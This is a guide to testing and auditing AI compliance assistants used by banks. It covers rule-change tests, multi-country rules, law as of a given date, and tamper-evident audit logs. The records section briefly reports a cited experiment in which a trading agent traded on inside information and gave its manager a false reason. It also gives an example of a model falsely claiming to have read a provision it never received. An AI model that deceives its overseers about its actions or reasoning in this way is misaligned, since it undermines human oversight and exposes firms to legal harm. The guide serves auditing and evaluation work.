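
Llama Guard 3 is a guard model, meaning one trained to screen text for harmful content. It normally checks text against a fixed list of 14 kinds of harm, which the researchers replaced with the regulatory rule. It answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half the cases are violations. This result is a good reason not to use a safety filter for compliance checks, but it is weak evidence about models trained for compliance.

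All five are older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three of the general-purpose models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are most relevant to a bank with a local system.

### Ignored rules or easy cases

One explanation for these results is that the models ignore the rule. Another is that the case description and the model's prior knowledge are enough to settle most cases. If a hospital emails a patient's records to a stranger, a lawyer will call it a violation even without seeing the privacy rule. In such a case, an unchanged verdict is not evidence of a fault.

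Good evidence suggests that many of the cases are easy in this sense. In their August audit, Sadhu and colleagues tried a word-count model on the same collection, after removing the field that states the outcome. Given one violating and one complying case, the model ranked them correctly about 90% of the time with the rule included and 93% without it. So the case descriptions contain strong clues to the verdict.

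To examine the harder cases, Sadhu and colleagues used a rule-necessity control, which selected the cases that each model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the sample. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% across all cases. The researchers conclude that the models are much more sensitive to the rule when the outcome depends on it.

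This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected cases where the verdict changed when the correct rule was removed, and a swap also removes the correct rule. They calculated that 67% to 72% of verdicts would change by chance, given how often each model answered "compliant" before and after the swap. Only Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdicts clearly more often than its chance rate. Reversing the rule changed just 33% to 52% of verdicts on the selected cases, although each model had only 31 to 53 such cases.

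The control therefore shows that the models use the rule at least sometimes, but not that they apply it properly. It also can't identify a set of hard cases for general use, because only six cases in the whole sample needed the rule for all four general-purpose models.

Part of the low sensitivity may come from the test itself. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words, so the clause that decides the case was sometimes missing. Sensitivity also depends on the kind of case. When the researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B on contracts, with a statement about the contract in place of the rule, its accuracy was 79% and its average rule sensitivity was 32%, compared with a sensitivity of 8% on the original cases. A bank therefore can't assume that a paper's rule sensitivity score will hold for its own cases.

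Both explanations are probably partly right. Most of the cases are easy enough to judge without the rule, and these models use the rule unreliably on the few that aren't.

### Asking for the clause doesn't fix it

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models would do better if they had to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict. They used the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had stayed the same through every change to the rule. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. They also adjusted the internal activity of two Llama models as they answered, to push them towards "compliant" or "non-compliant", but no setting helped significantly.

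The fixes tested in these experiments may still help. The Llama models were already right on more than 92% of the cases in question, so their accuracy had little room to improve. The researchers also measured only whether the fixes made verdicts more accurate, not whether they made verdicts depend more on the rule.

Other results confirm that a model can cite a rule without applying it. The August audit included Latent Policy Guard, a guard model that accepts written policies. It picked the right clause from a list 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed.

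Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found a similar gap in seven open-weight models that wrote out their reasoning. In one experiment, they gave a model the facts of a human rights case and asked whether those facts breached the right to private life, then whether they breached the ban on torture. Changing the legal question changed 30% to 77% of verdicts in their tests on human rights and US Supreme Court cases. Across all their tests, the models named the right legal authority in 67% to 100% of answers. An unchanged verdict may be correct, since the facts might breach both rules or neither, so the researchers consider pairs of questions with different correct verdicts a cleaner test.

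Letting the model reason before it answers is more promising. The August audit tested this with sets of four questions, each combining two versions of a rule with two cases. In one set, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant retail account below $1,000 or a dormant institutional account below $5,000. The other version of the rule swaps these limits. Both cases involve an account with $2,500, one retail and one institutional:

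| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violates | Complies |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Complies | Violates |

Each set pairs two rules with two cases. Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so a system can't get all four verdicts right by looking at only the rule or only the case. Random guessing would get all four right in 1 set out of 16. Llama-3.1-8B got no sets fully right when it had to answer in one word, but got 74% fully right when it could reason step by step. Although the 74% comes from only 40 sets, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 85%, it suggests that the one-word format explains part of the poor performance. A bank should test a system with the same prompt and the same opportunity to reason that it will have in use.

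### A test on newer models

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Chinese environmental law. It gave them the facts of real enforcement cases with the original legal provision, then the same facts with an altered one. In one case, a group had dumped wastewater in an abandoned fishpond and later cleaned it up. The original provision allowed the authority to waive the penalty for a first violation with minor consequences, while the altered provision required a reduced penalty.

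A model passed only if it was right under both versions. The five best models in the study, which include GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored between 70 and 78 out of 100. These scores are much better than the older models' results would suggest, but the two tests measure different things. Some of the changes shouldn't affect the verdict, so a model could pass those by repeating its first answer. A model could also fail because it got the original version wrong, which has nothing to do with the change. Yang and colleagues don't report these cases separately.

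Even these models failed roughly a quarter of the time when given the altered provision, so a bank that uses a frontier model has good reason to run its own test.

### New, amended and in-house rules

Whether a verdict depends on the rule matters when the rule differs from what the model learned in training. If the two match and the rule stays the same, the question may not matter much to a bank whose verdicts are correct.

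Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. An amendment then reverses the correct verdict in 50 of them. If the model's verdicts don't change, and it was right on 45 of those 50 cases before, it is now right on only 5. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%, but it is wrong on 90% of the cases the amendment affects. The bank most needs help with these cases, because its staff are still used to the old rule.

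A new regulation causes a similar problem, because there may be no enforcement cases for the model to have learned from, and it may apply whatever older law looks most similar. Rules specific to one firm are harder still. The bank's own policy might require staff to tell the head of compliance about an outage within one hour, and the model has probably never seen that policy. Its training data may contain plenty of policies with other limits, and a verdict based on them will be right only when both limits give the same result.

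Prior knowledge can be useful. If someone pastes in the wrong provision, a good assistant should notice that it doesn't fit the case and report the mismatch, because giving a verdict from memory would hide the mistake.

### Scoring ten pairs

A bank can test whether a verdict depends on the rule by using pairs of questions that keep the case the same but change the rule enough to reverse the correct verdict. The invented example below uses a simplified rule that a firm must send its initial report within four hours of classifying an incident as major. The tester raises the limit to eight hours for cases 1 to 5 and lowers it to two hours for cases 6 to 10.

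| Case | Report sent after | Limit | Correct verdicts | System's verdicts | Changed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 h | 4 h → 8 h | violates → complies | violates → complies | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5.5 h | 4 h → 8 h | violates → complies | violates → complies | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 6 h | 4 h → 8 h | violates → complies | violates → violates | No | No |
| 4 | 7 h | 4 h → 8 h | violates → complies | violates → violates | No | No |
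| 5 | 7.5 h | 4 h → 8 h | violates → complies | complies → violates | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2.5 h | 4 h → 2 h | complies → violates | complies → violates | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 3 h | 4 h → 2 h | complies → violates | complies → violates | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 3.25 h | 4 h → 2 h | complies → violates | complies → complies | No | No |
| 9 | 3.5 h | 4 h → 2 h | complies → violates | complies → complies | No | No |
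| 10 | 3.75 h | 4 h → 2 h | complies → violates | complies → complies | No | No |

The system is right on nine of the ten cases under the real rule, so an ordinary accuracy test would score it at 90%. Its verdict changes in five of the ten pairs, so its rule sensitivity is 50%. The bank should use the share of pairs in which the system is right under both versions of the rule, which is only four in ten, or 40%.

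In case 5, the system changes its verdict in response to the new limit but gets both verdicts wrong, perhaps because it compares the numbers the wrong way round. Rule sensitivity still counts this as a success. The three changes in the October study have the same weakness, because nobody worked out the correct verdict for each altered rule. For example, if a data protection case is paired with a money-laundering rule, the best answer may be that the rule doesn't apply, but the models could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant".

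The limit should go up in some pairs and down in others. If it only went up, a system could do well by answering "complies" whenever it saw a long deadline, without comparing the deadline with the facts of the case.

The test also needs pairs in which the verdict should stay the same. In some, the tester can change the limit without changing the correct verdict, such as from four hours to five for a report that took seven. In others, the tester can reword the question and leave the rule alone. When Sadhu, Arora and Seth reworded the question in human rights cases, 14% to 23% of verdicts changed. If a system's verdicts are that unstable, some of the changes in the main test are probably random too. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) suggests other variations, including similar statutes that don't apply and invented legal references.

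The tester should run each version in a new conversation, so that the system can't repeat its first verdict. If the system searches for rules itself, the tester has to alter the rule in a test copy of the document collection and check that the search returns the altered text. Otherwise a search failure would look like a failure to apply the rule. The tester should also delete the rule in a few cases and check whether the system reports that it has no rule to apply.

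Ten pairs are enough to expose a serious problem but too few to justify approving a system. By the Wilson formula, four out of ten is consistent with a true rate from 17% to 69%. Even ten passes out of ten would only support a failure rate below about 26%. The bank in the earlier specification could turn each of its 60 test procedures with a known gap into a pair by changing the rule so that the procedure complies. The system passes a pair if it reports the gap under the real rule and does not report it under the altered one. Passing all 60 pairs would support the same 5% limit as before.

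## Handling several jurisdictions and changing law

An assistant may correctly apply a rule that is out of date or from the wrong country. International banks face both problems because the same event can fall under different rules in different places, and any of those rules can change.

### One outage, two supervisors

Suppose the bank in the hypothetical Saturday case belongs to a group that also owns a US bank, and both banks use the payment system that failed. EU rules require the EU bank to report by 14:00 on Saturday. A rule that US federal bank regulators adopted in November 2021 requires the US bank to notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is roughly an incident that materially disrupts the bank's services or is reasonably likely to. If the US bank determines this at 10:00 on Saturday,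 when the EU bank classifies the outage, its deadline is 22:00 on Sunday in the EU bank's time zone.

"When do we report?" now involves five steps:

1. Decide which regimes apply. This depends on which companies the outage affected and which licences they hold, and the question mentions neither.
2. Find the matching provisions. The EU text speaks of a "major" incident and the US text of a "notification incident", so a search for one term may miss the other.
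3. Classify each pair of provisions as agreeing, conflicting or silent on one side.
4. Choose between one group-wide rule, set at the strictest level, and separate local rules.
5. Send true conflicts to counsel.

For the outage, the third step gives this result:

| Point | EU bank | US bank | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice to the supervisor | Required | Required | Agree |
| Latest time | 4 hours after classification and 24 hours after awareness | 36 hours after determination | Differ |
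| Later reports | Intermediate and final reports | The rule asks only for the first notice | US rule silent |

A group-wide four-hour deadline would satisfy both rules and give staff only one deadline to remember. The strictest rule is harder to identify when the requirements can't be ranked on a single scale. If the US bank adopted the EU definition of a major incident, it might report outages that its own regulator doesn't require it to report and still miss some that it does. The group therefore probably needs a common deadline but separate definitions for each jurisdiction.

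The group can obey both rules, so they do not truly conflict. They would conflict if, for example, one supervisor demanded details that another country's secrecy law forbade the group to share. An assistant can flag such a conflict, but a lawyer has to decide how to handle it.

### Finding the right law in each country

A question may mention several places that play different roles. A bank's question, for example, might involve a customer in Dubai, a branch in Frankfurt and a server in Dublin. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (2026) studies this kind of ambiguity in Arabic and English questions about public services. Many systems restrict the search to one jurisdiction, which helps only if they pick the right one.

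Retrieval systems can also give incomplete answers when a question covers several jurisdictions. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) tested one such system on 50 questions about AI rules around the world. Its answers scored 0.92 for relevance when the question concerned a single jurisdiction or other entity, but 0.75 when it concerned several jurisdictions. Grounding stayed about the same (0.86 and 0.88). Meaning-based search tends to return many similar passages from one country and none from the others, so the answer is well supported but covers only part of the question. A bank can avoid this by running a separate search for each regime and telling the user which searches found nothing.

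A larger test covered the laws of the 50 US states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to two commercial survey tools and to STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop. The answer key came from tables that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling each year. Westlaw's tool got 58% right, Lexis+ AI 64% and STARA 83%.

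The commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered "yes" 596 times, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that existed. When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food aid from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool cited unrelated sections for Alaska, which has no such law, and Lexis+ AI missed Alabama's law.

The attorneys had missed some laws too. In one category, STARA found nine of the ten states in the official tables and five more that belonged there. Correcting omissions like these raised its score to 92%. The researchers made these corrections only for STARA's apparent errors, so the 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores. A bank that tests an assistant against its own table of national rules should likewise check the law wherever the two differ before counting the difference as the assistant's error.

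### Agreeing, conflicting or silent

*RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the third step on drug regulation, using 101 pairs of requirements from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agencies agree in 42 pairs and diverge in 38. In the remaining 21, one agency regulates something the other does not address. On gene therapy, for example, the FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up, whereas the EMA leaves the period to case-by-case assessment.

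The main score is macro-F1. For each label, the F1 score combines precision (how often the system is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the pairs that deserve the label get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, so the 21 silent pairs count as much as the 42 that agree. A system that always answered "agree" would be right on 42% of the pairs, but its F1 would be 0.59 for that label and zero for the other two, for a macro-F1 of 0.20.

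| Method | Agree | Diverge | Silent | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reading both texts | 0.905 | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| Obligation graph built with the same model | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Shared words plus simple rules | 0.718 | 0.466 | 0.334 | 0.511 |
| Entailment model | 0.279 | 0.383 | 0.025 | 0.233 |

The graph method reduces each text to who must do what, under which conditions and how strong the duty is, then compares the results. This can remove the detail that matters. In the gene-therapy pair, both texts were reduced to "recommended", so the method labelled the pair "agree", while the model that read the full texts detected the 15 years. Vendors often present such graphs as an improvement on plain text, so a buyer should ask for a comparison like this one. With only 101 pairs, though, the two methods' uncertainty ranges just touch.

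The entailment model, the kind of inference model that RePASs uses, fails when a rule is missing because none of its possible answers means that there is no rule. Claude did much better because its prompt defined the absence of a rule as one of the possible answers.

Silence is harder to detect in a real rulebook, because the system has to establish that no matching provision exists anywhere, and a search that misses a provision returns the same empty result as one with nothing to find. Suppose one regime has 100 obligations, and a second regime matches 80 of them and is silent on 20. A search that misses 22.6% of the right passages, as the three-step system did on the Abu Dhabi rules, would fail to find about 18 of the 80. The assistant would report that the second regime is silent on 38 obligations, and it would be wrong about nearly half of them.

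The benchmark avoids this problem because Wu and colleagues gave the models pairs of provisions that people had already matched. They took 59 pairs from specialists' published comparisons and matched the other 42 themselves. The models therefore didn't have to do the harder half of the work, which is finding the two provisions and recognising that they cover the same point, so the 0.830 measures only the third step.

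The labels are also uncertain. The two annotators work on AI products for regulatory documents and clinical trials, and neither has formal credentials in regulatory affairs. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85), though they worked from different instructions, and they treat all 21 silent labels as provisional. Their definition counts "shall" against "should" as a divergence, but under the graph method's instructions such a difference doesn't have to count as one. A bank has to settle this, because the choice between the two words may separate a binding rule from a guideline.

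"Diverge" covers both rules that differ in strictness and rules that are incompatible, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can identify which pairs to send to counsel. Wu and colleagues say the benchmark is not sufficient for deployment or procurement decisions.

### Moving a system to another country

A bank that has tuned an assistant on one country's rules may hope to reuse it elsewhere. Deußer and colleagues took the adapters they had trained on the Abu Dhabi rules and applied them, unchanged, to 150 questions about Australian case law. Two of the three models got worse:

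| Model | RePASs without the adapter | RePASs with the Abu Dhabi adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.477 | 0.453 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.559 | 0.586 |

The losses came mainly from coverage, which fell from 0.377 to 0.238 for Qwen and from 0.151 to 0.013 for Gemma. Both models had learned to write terse, rulebook-style answers, which cover little of a long court judgment. Teuken improved because its training had mostly taught it to contradict its sources less, which helps with any kind of text.

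Passages in the Abu Dhabi collection are short numbered provisions that usually state who must do what. Those in the Australian collection are long extracts from judges' reasoning, with the answer spread across the extract and seldom phrased as an obligation. An extract may also include arguments that the court later rejects, so RePASs can mark an accurate summary as contradicting its source. Search did not cause the losses. After the researchers retrained the search model on Australian questions, Recall@10 reached 0.923, well above the Abu Dhabi result.

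The test changed both the country and the type of text, so it doesn't show how an Abu Dhabi adapter would do on, say, Singapore's financial rulebook. Deußer and colleagues advise firms to build separate training data for each regime, which is the safer course until someone tests an adapter on another country's financial rules.

CompliBench tests models on the same type of material under different laws. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025) asked six models which articles of Brazilian, Singaporean or Canadian privacy law a piece of Android code breaches. All three laws deal with consent, for instance, but with different scope and exceptions. GPT-4o had the best combined score for judging code under Brazil's law (0.434) but came fifth under Singapore's (0.347). Claude 3.5 Sonnet led under Singapore's law (0.381)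 and Canada's (0.432).

The gaps are small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is of little use now, but it shows why a bank should test a product separately on each country's law. CompliBench specifies which law to apply, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose the right regime or compare regimes.

Language is another source of error. Deußer and colleagues tested only English texts, and the 2026 evidence on other languages does not cover regulation. *XHotpotQA* (2026) tests models on general questions that require combining several facts. Qwen2 72B scored 62 out of 100 in English and 57 in French, but 23 in Arabic and 13 in Persian. GPT-4o mini scored higher in French (57) than in English (51), and 42 in Arabic. Translation quality and the spelling of names may explain some of these gaps, and both models are old. A bank should still test an assistant in every language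 in which its rules are written or its staff ask questions.

Specialist models have similar limits. *FinGuard* (2026) presents a model, built from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, that detected breaches of Chinese financial rules better than much larger general models. Its developers list three limitations that apply to many such products: the model covers only one country, it covers only one language, and its documents show the rules as they stood when the developers collected them.

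### Five regimes at 90% each

An answer for a whole group is fully right only if it is right for every country. If an assistant is right 90% of the time in each regime and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five regimes right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

To get all five regimes right 90% of the time, an assistant would need to be right about 98% of the time in each. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that the error rate is at most 2% takes 150 test cases without a failure per regime, or 750 in total. A single group-wide rule reduces the testing needed, because specialists can work out the strictest deadline once and staff then need only that answer.

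Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model, prompt and search software serve every regime. If the assistant always failed in all five regimes together, it would get everything right 90% of the time. If its errors never coincided, that would drop to 50%. For a case in between, suppose that 5% of the time the assistant misunderstands the outage and gets all five regimes wrong. Separate errors bring the total in each regime to 10%. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

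0.95 × (0.90 / 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.72.

Correlation of this kind makes a fully correct answer more likely, but it also makes the failures worse. In this example, the assistant is wrong about all five countries on at least one question in 20, compared with one in 100,000 if the errors were independent. Agreement between the five answers is also weaker evidence that they are right, since a single mistake could have produced them all.

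Human reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the system. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that looks for compliance gaps under three regulatory frameworks. Its developers estimate that it found 96% of gaps while running alongside people, but warn that the system and the manual process may miss the same gaps, which would then go unnoticed.

An average score across countries hides the differences between them. The bank should report the share of questions on which the assistant gets every regime right and, separately, its score for the worst regime.

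### The law on a given date

The AI Act challenge shows how quickly a test can go out of date. Virgolin and colleagues based their answer key on the law as of 1 May 2026 but kept testing until about mid-August, after the amendment took effect on 27 July. An assistant tested in those last weeks could lose marks for using the current text.

One question is whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before 2 August 2026. Under the original Article 111(2), it applies only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. For example, if a bank put a credit-scoring system into service in June 2026 and plans a major redesign for January 2027, the redesign would bring the system under the Act.

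The amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ties this cut-off to the date the high-risk rules start to apply. For credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III, that date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls this a significant postponement. The January redesign is now too early to bring the bank's system under the high-risk rules. The system would stay outside them unless its design changed significantly again on or after 2 December 2027, although the Act's bans on certain practices would still apply.

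The same facts lead to the answer "yes" under one version and "no" under the next. Good advice on 26 July would have mentioned both versions, because the old text was still in force but the Official Journal had published the new one two days earlier.

At least two more of the questions that systems most often got wrong, on content or citations, concern provisions that the amendment changed. One is about an industrial robot covered by the EU's machinery law, which the amendment moved to a different part of Annex I. Another is about using sensitive personal data to correct bias, which the amendment also allows for companies that use high-risk systems and for other AI systems and models.

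Language models handle changes in the law badly without help. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on the date. The questions were written with a model's help and checked by experts. In one, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and costs the company €1.2 million. The company can't recover the full loss because the law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap of €1.5 million would cover it.

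The study compared models with no sources, models that could search the web, and models given only the versions of the law in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often each reached a fully correct conclusion.

| Questions and model | No sources (%) | Web search (%) | Versions in force on the date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training: GPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Law changed after training: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 |
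| An earlier version applies: GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| An earlier version applies: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 |

Many of the questions have only two possible conclusions, so a guess is often right. Without sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Web search helped unevenly. Models that used it did worse on questions about events before late 2014, probably because search engines favour current texts. Date filtering helped most, but the reasoning was still fully correct on only about half the questions.

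The filter was easy to apply because every question contained a date that simple software could extract. For a question with no date, such as "Payments down since 7, when do we report", an assistant needs to take the date from the case file or ask for it.

### Controls for dates and coverage

The most useful control is to store every version of a provision with its dates, as a separate entry. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) argues that legal search should treat validity and provenance as fixed constraints, because similarity in meaning can't show whether a provision was in force on a given day. For Article 111(2), the entries might look like this:

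| Field | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | AI Act, Art. 111(2), original | AI Act, Art. 111(2), as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 |
| In force | 1 August 2024 to 26 July 2026 | From 27 July 2026 |
| Cut-off for credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Territory | EU | EU |
| Checked by | Name and date | Name and date |

The entry for a legal text needs both the date the text enters into force and the date its duties apply, which can be more than a year apart. Parts of one amendment may also start to apply at different times. For example, the new bans in the AI Act amendment have applied only since 2 December 2026.

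A bank shouldn't delete old versions of rules, because it may need them to judge past conduct. The gap-analysis specification above fails any draft that relies on a repealed rule, which makes sense for procedures that will govern future incidents. But if the bank is reviewing how it handled a December 2024 outage, the repealed EBA guidelines are the right source.

The bank should also get consolidated texts from an official or specialist publisher rather than ask a model to work amendments into the old wording. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. It also cites evidence that outdated documents can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, and that stating when the old text stopped applying helps larger models.

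After an amendment, the bank has to revise its test questions before it retests the assistant. If each question lists the provisions it depends on, the compliance team can quickly find the answers that need review. The tasks in *LexKairos* (2026) are a good basis for short checks: give the date a version took effect, name the version in force on a certain day, and decide whether a given version applied on that day. Amendments also supply real examples for the rule-change test in the previous section, such as the credit-scoring case, where the facts stay the same but the correct verdict reverses. A few questions about unchanged provisions will show whether the update broke anything else.

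The last control is to refuse questions outside the covered regimes, and instructing the model to do so isn't enough. Prior and colleagues told their models to reply with a fixed sentence when they had too little information. Without sources, GPT-5.1 never gave that reply to any of the 115 questions about recent amendments, even though it got most of the conclusions wrong. Ordinary software can enforce the limit more reliably by comparing the company, country, subject and date with the permitted-use statement before the question reaches the model. If any of these falls outside the statement, the user gets a "not covered" message and the name of someone to ask.

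Tests of this control should include questions about a country the assistant doesn't cover, an event older than its earliest documents, and two countries of which it covers only one. In the last case, the assistant should answer for the covered country and say that it doesn't cover the other. Otherwise, the user may assume that the answer applies to both.

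## Keeping records and working with auditors

An auditor usually sees an assistant's answer months after someone at the bank acted on it. By then the rule may have changed, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the analyst who checked the answer may have left. The auditor still has to establish what the user asked, which version of which text the system used, what it answered, and who changed or approved the answer and why.

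In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision by a securities-trading AI agent from the records alone. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to do this. The studies most often recorded the agent's own account of its reasoning, and least often whether identical inputs led to the same decision. Most compliance assistants only fetch text and write about it, so a complete record of their work should be easier to keep.

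### One complete record

Suppose the invented bank from the one-page specification asks its assistant to check its incident procedure, which lets staff leave weekend incidents until Monday noon. The search finds the paragraph that removes the weekend extension for banks, but the filter drops it, as in the earlier example. The entries below are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 1147; 3 November 2026, 09:12 UTC |
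| User and purpose | Analyst A; gap analysis of incident procedures |
| Request | "Does section 4.2 meet the deadline for initial reports?" |
| Document under review | Incident procedure, version 3.1 |
| Rules searched | Delegated Regulation 2025/301, text in force on 3 November 2026 |
| Passages found | Article 5(4), score 0.94; Article 5(1), 0.91; Article 5(5), 0.67 |
| Passages given to the model | Article 5(1) and 5(4); the filter dropped 5(5) for scoring below 0.70 |
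| Model and settings | Vendor's version identifier; instruction template 7; search settings 12 |
| Answer, word for word | "Section 4.2 complies. Article 5(4) allows reports by noon on the next working day." |
| Change | Analyst A, 10:05: replaced "complies" with "gap" |
| Grounds | Article 5(5) removes the extension for a bank's initial report; analyst read Article 5 in full |
| Approval | Head of compliance, 4 November, 15:30: corrected version approved |
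| Follow-up | Procedure owner to amend section 4.2 by 13 November; system owner to review the filter |

A bank's records could easily omit the passages that the filter dropped. An auditor could then see that paragraph 5 never reached the model, but not whether the search missed it or the filter removed it, and the two faults need different repairs. The record also has to keep the original answer after the analyst corrects it. If the bank keeps only the final version, it loses the evidence that its reviewer caught an error and the data for working out how often reviewers catch them.

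The recorded grounds for a decision should name the provision or fact that settled it. An entry such as "Reviewed, no issues" would let an auditor confirm little more than that someone clicked a button.

Each answer also needs a link to records about the system itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use that day, which customers had access, who approved the launch, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. According to the paper, many firms have this information scattered across software logs, configuration files and email threads.

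### A log, a citation and an explanation

A log of events, a citation and a model's explanation are different kinds of evidence of how a system reached its answer, though people often treat them as interchangeable. In the example, the log shows that the filter dropped paragraph 5 before the model wrote anything. The citation points to paragraph 4, which exists and does grant an extension. If the analyst had then asked the model how it reached its conclusion, and it had replied, "I reviewed all of Article 5 and found no exception that applies to the bank," that explanation would have been false, because the model never received paragraph 5.

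A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and it need not match the process that produced the answer. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent traded on inside information and gave its manager a false reason for the trade. They also cite a study of financial classification in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers.

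A citation gives the reader something to check, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the passage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' records, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. A false item in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action while supporting nothing. Cited text can also have little influence on the answer, as with the guard model that picked the right clause but rarely changed its verdict when the clause changed.

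A complete log is stronger evidence than either, but it shows only the order of events. It doesn't establish that one event caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The log in the example proves that paragraph 4 was in the model's input when it answered "complies", but checking whether that paragraph decided the answer requires the rule-change test described earlier.

If the product provides the model's explanation, the bank can keep it in a field labelled as model-generated. Reviewers should not copy it into the reasons they record for their decision.

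### Storage that reveals tampering

Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail into three layers: capture, storage and use.

Capture relies on emitters, small pieces of software attached to the tools a firm already runs. Each one writes a structured entry when something happens, such as a new model going live, a change in search settings or a user's request. Staff enter human decisions in the same trail, and the design has three kinds:

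- **Approvals**, for example of a new model version.
- **Waivers**, which permit a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. The bank might allow two weeks' use of a collection that lacks the latest amendment.
- **Attestations**, which are signed statements, for example that testing is complete.

Each entry for a human decision records who made it, the reason, the systems it covers and any conditions. These entries share identifiers with the technical entries, so an auditor can see whether a change came before or after its approval.

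The storage layer only accepts additions, and it makes later edits visible with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function, here SHA-256, computes from a text. Even a one-letter change in the text gives a different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(record n, hₙ₋₁)

The first record uses a fixed starting word in place of an earlier fingerprint. Suppose someone later changes the approval date in record 1147 from 4 November to 2 November. The record no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and a program that recomputes the chain reports the mismatch. If the person also replaces that fingerprint, the mismatch moves to record 1148.

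The chain alone won't stop an administrator who controls the whole file. That person could alter record 1147 and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the last twenty records and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. A simple defence is to send the newest fingerprint every evening to someone outside the IT department, such as internal audit. If anyone then rewrites the file, its chain will no longer match that copy. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping services and digital signatures as stronger forms of this protection.

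The chain also does not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that every event has an entry. An auditor can check for missing entries by comparing the number of requests in the trail with a count from a separate source, such as the network's access records.

In the use layer, auditors verify the chain, filter the records to build a timeline, compare two versions of the system, and export a selection for an investigation. The system can log these exports, so the bank knows who has seen which records. A firm can also add its own rules to the record format. One of the researchers' examples is a rule that every launch must have prior approval, which an auditor can check by searching for launches without one.

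The researchers built a small open-source version to show that firms can add such a trail with few changes to their existing software. This version doesn't protect confidential content, so a bank would need to add access controls and encryption. The mortgage case is a thought experiment that illustrates the design but doesn't test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

### From a finding back to its evidence

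A long gap analysis may contain forty findings and draw on a log of thousands of events. An auditor who doubts one finding doesn't want to read the whole log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside an AI agent and links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. The links have types, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In the bank's case, the finding "section 4.2 has a gap" would have "supports" links from Article 5(5) and section 4.2. A "checked by" link would lead from the draft to the analyst's review. A finding that nobody reviewed is easy to spot because it has no "checked by" link.

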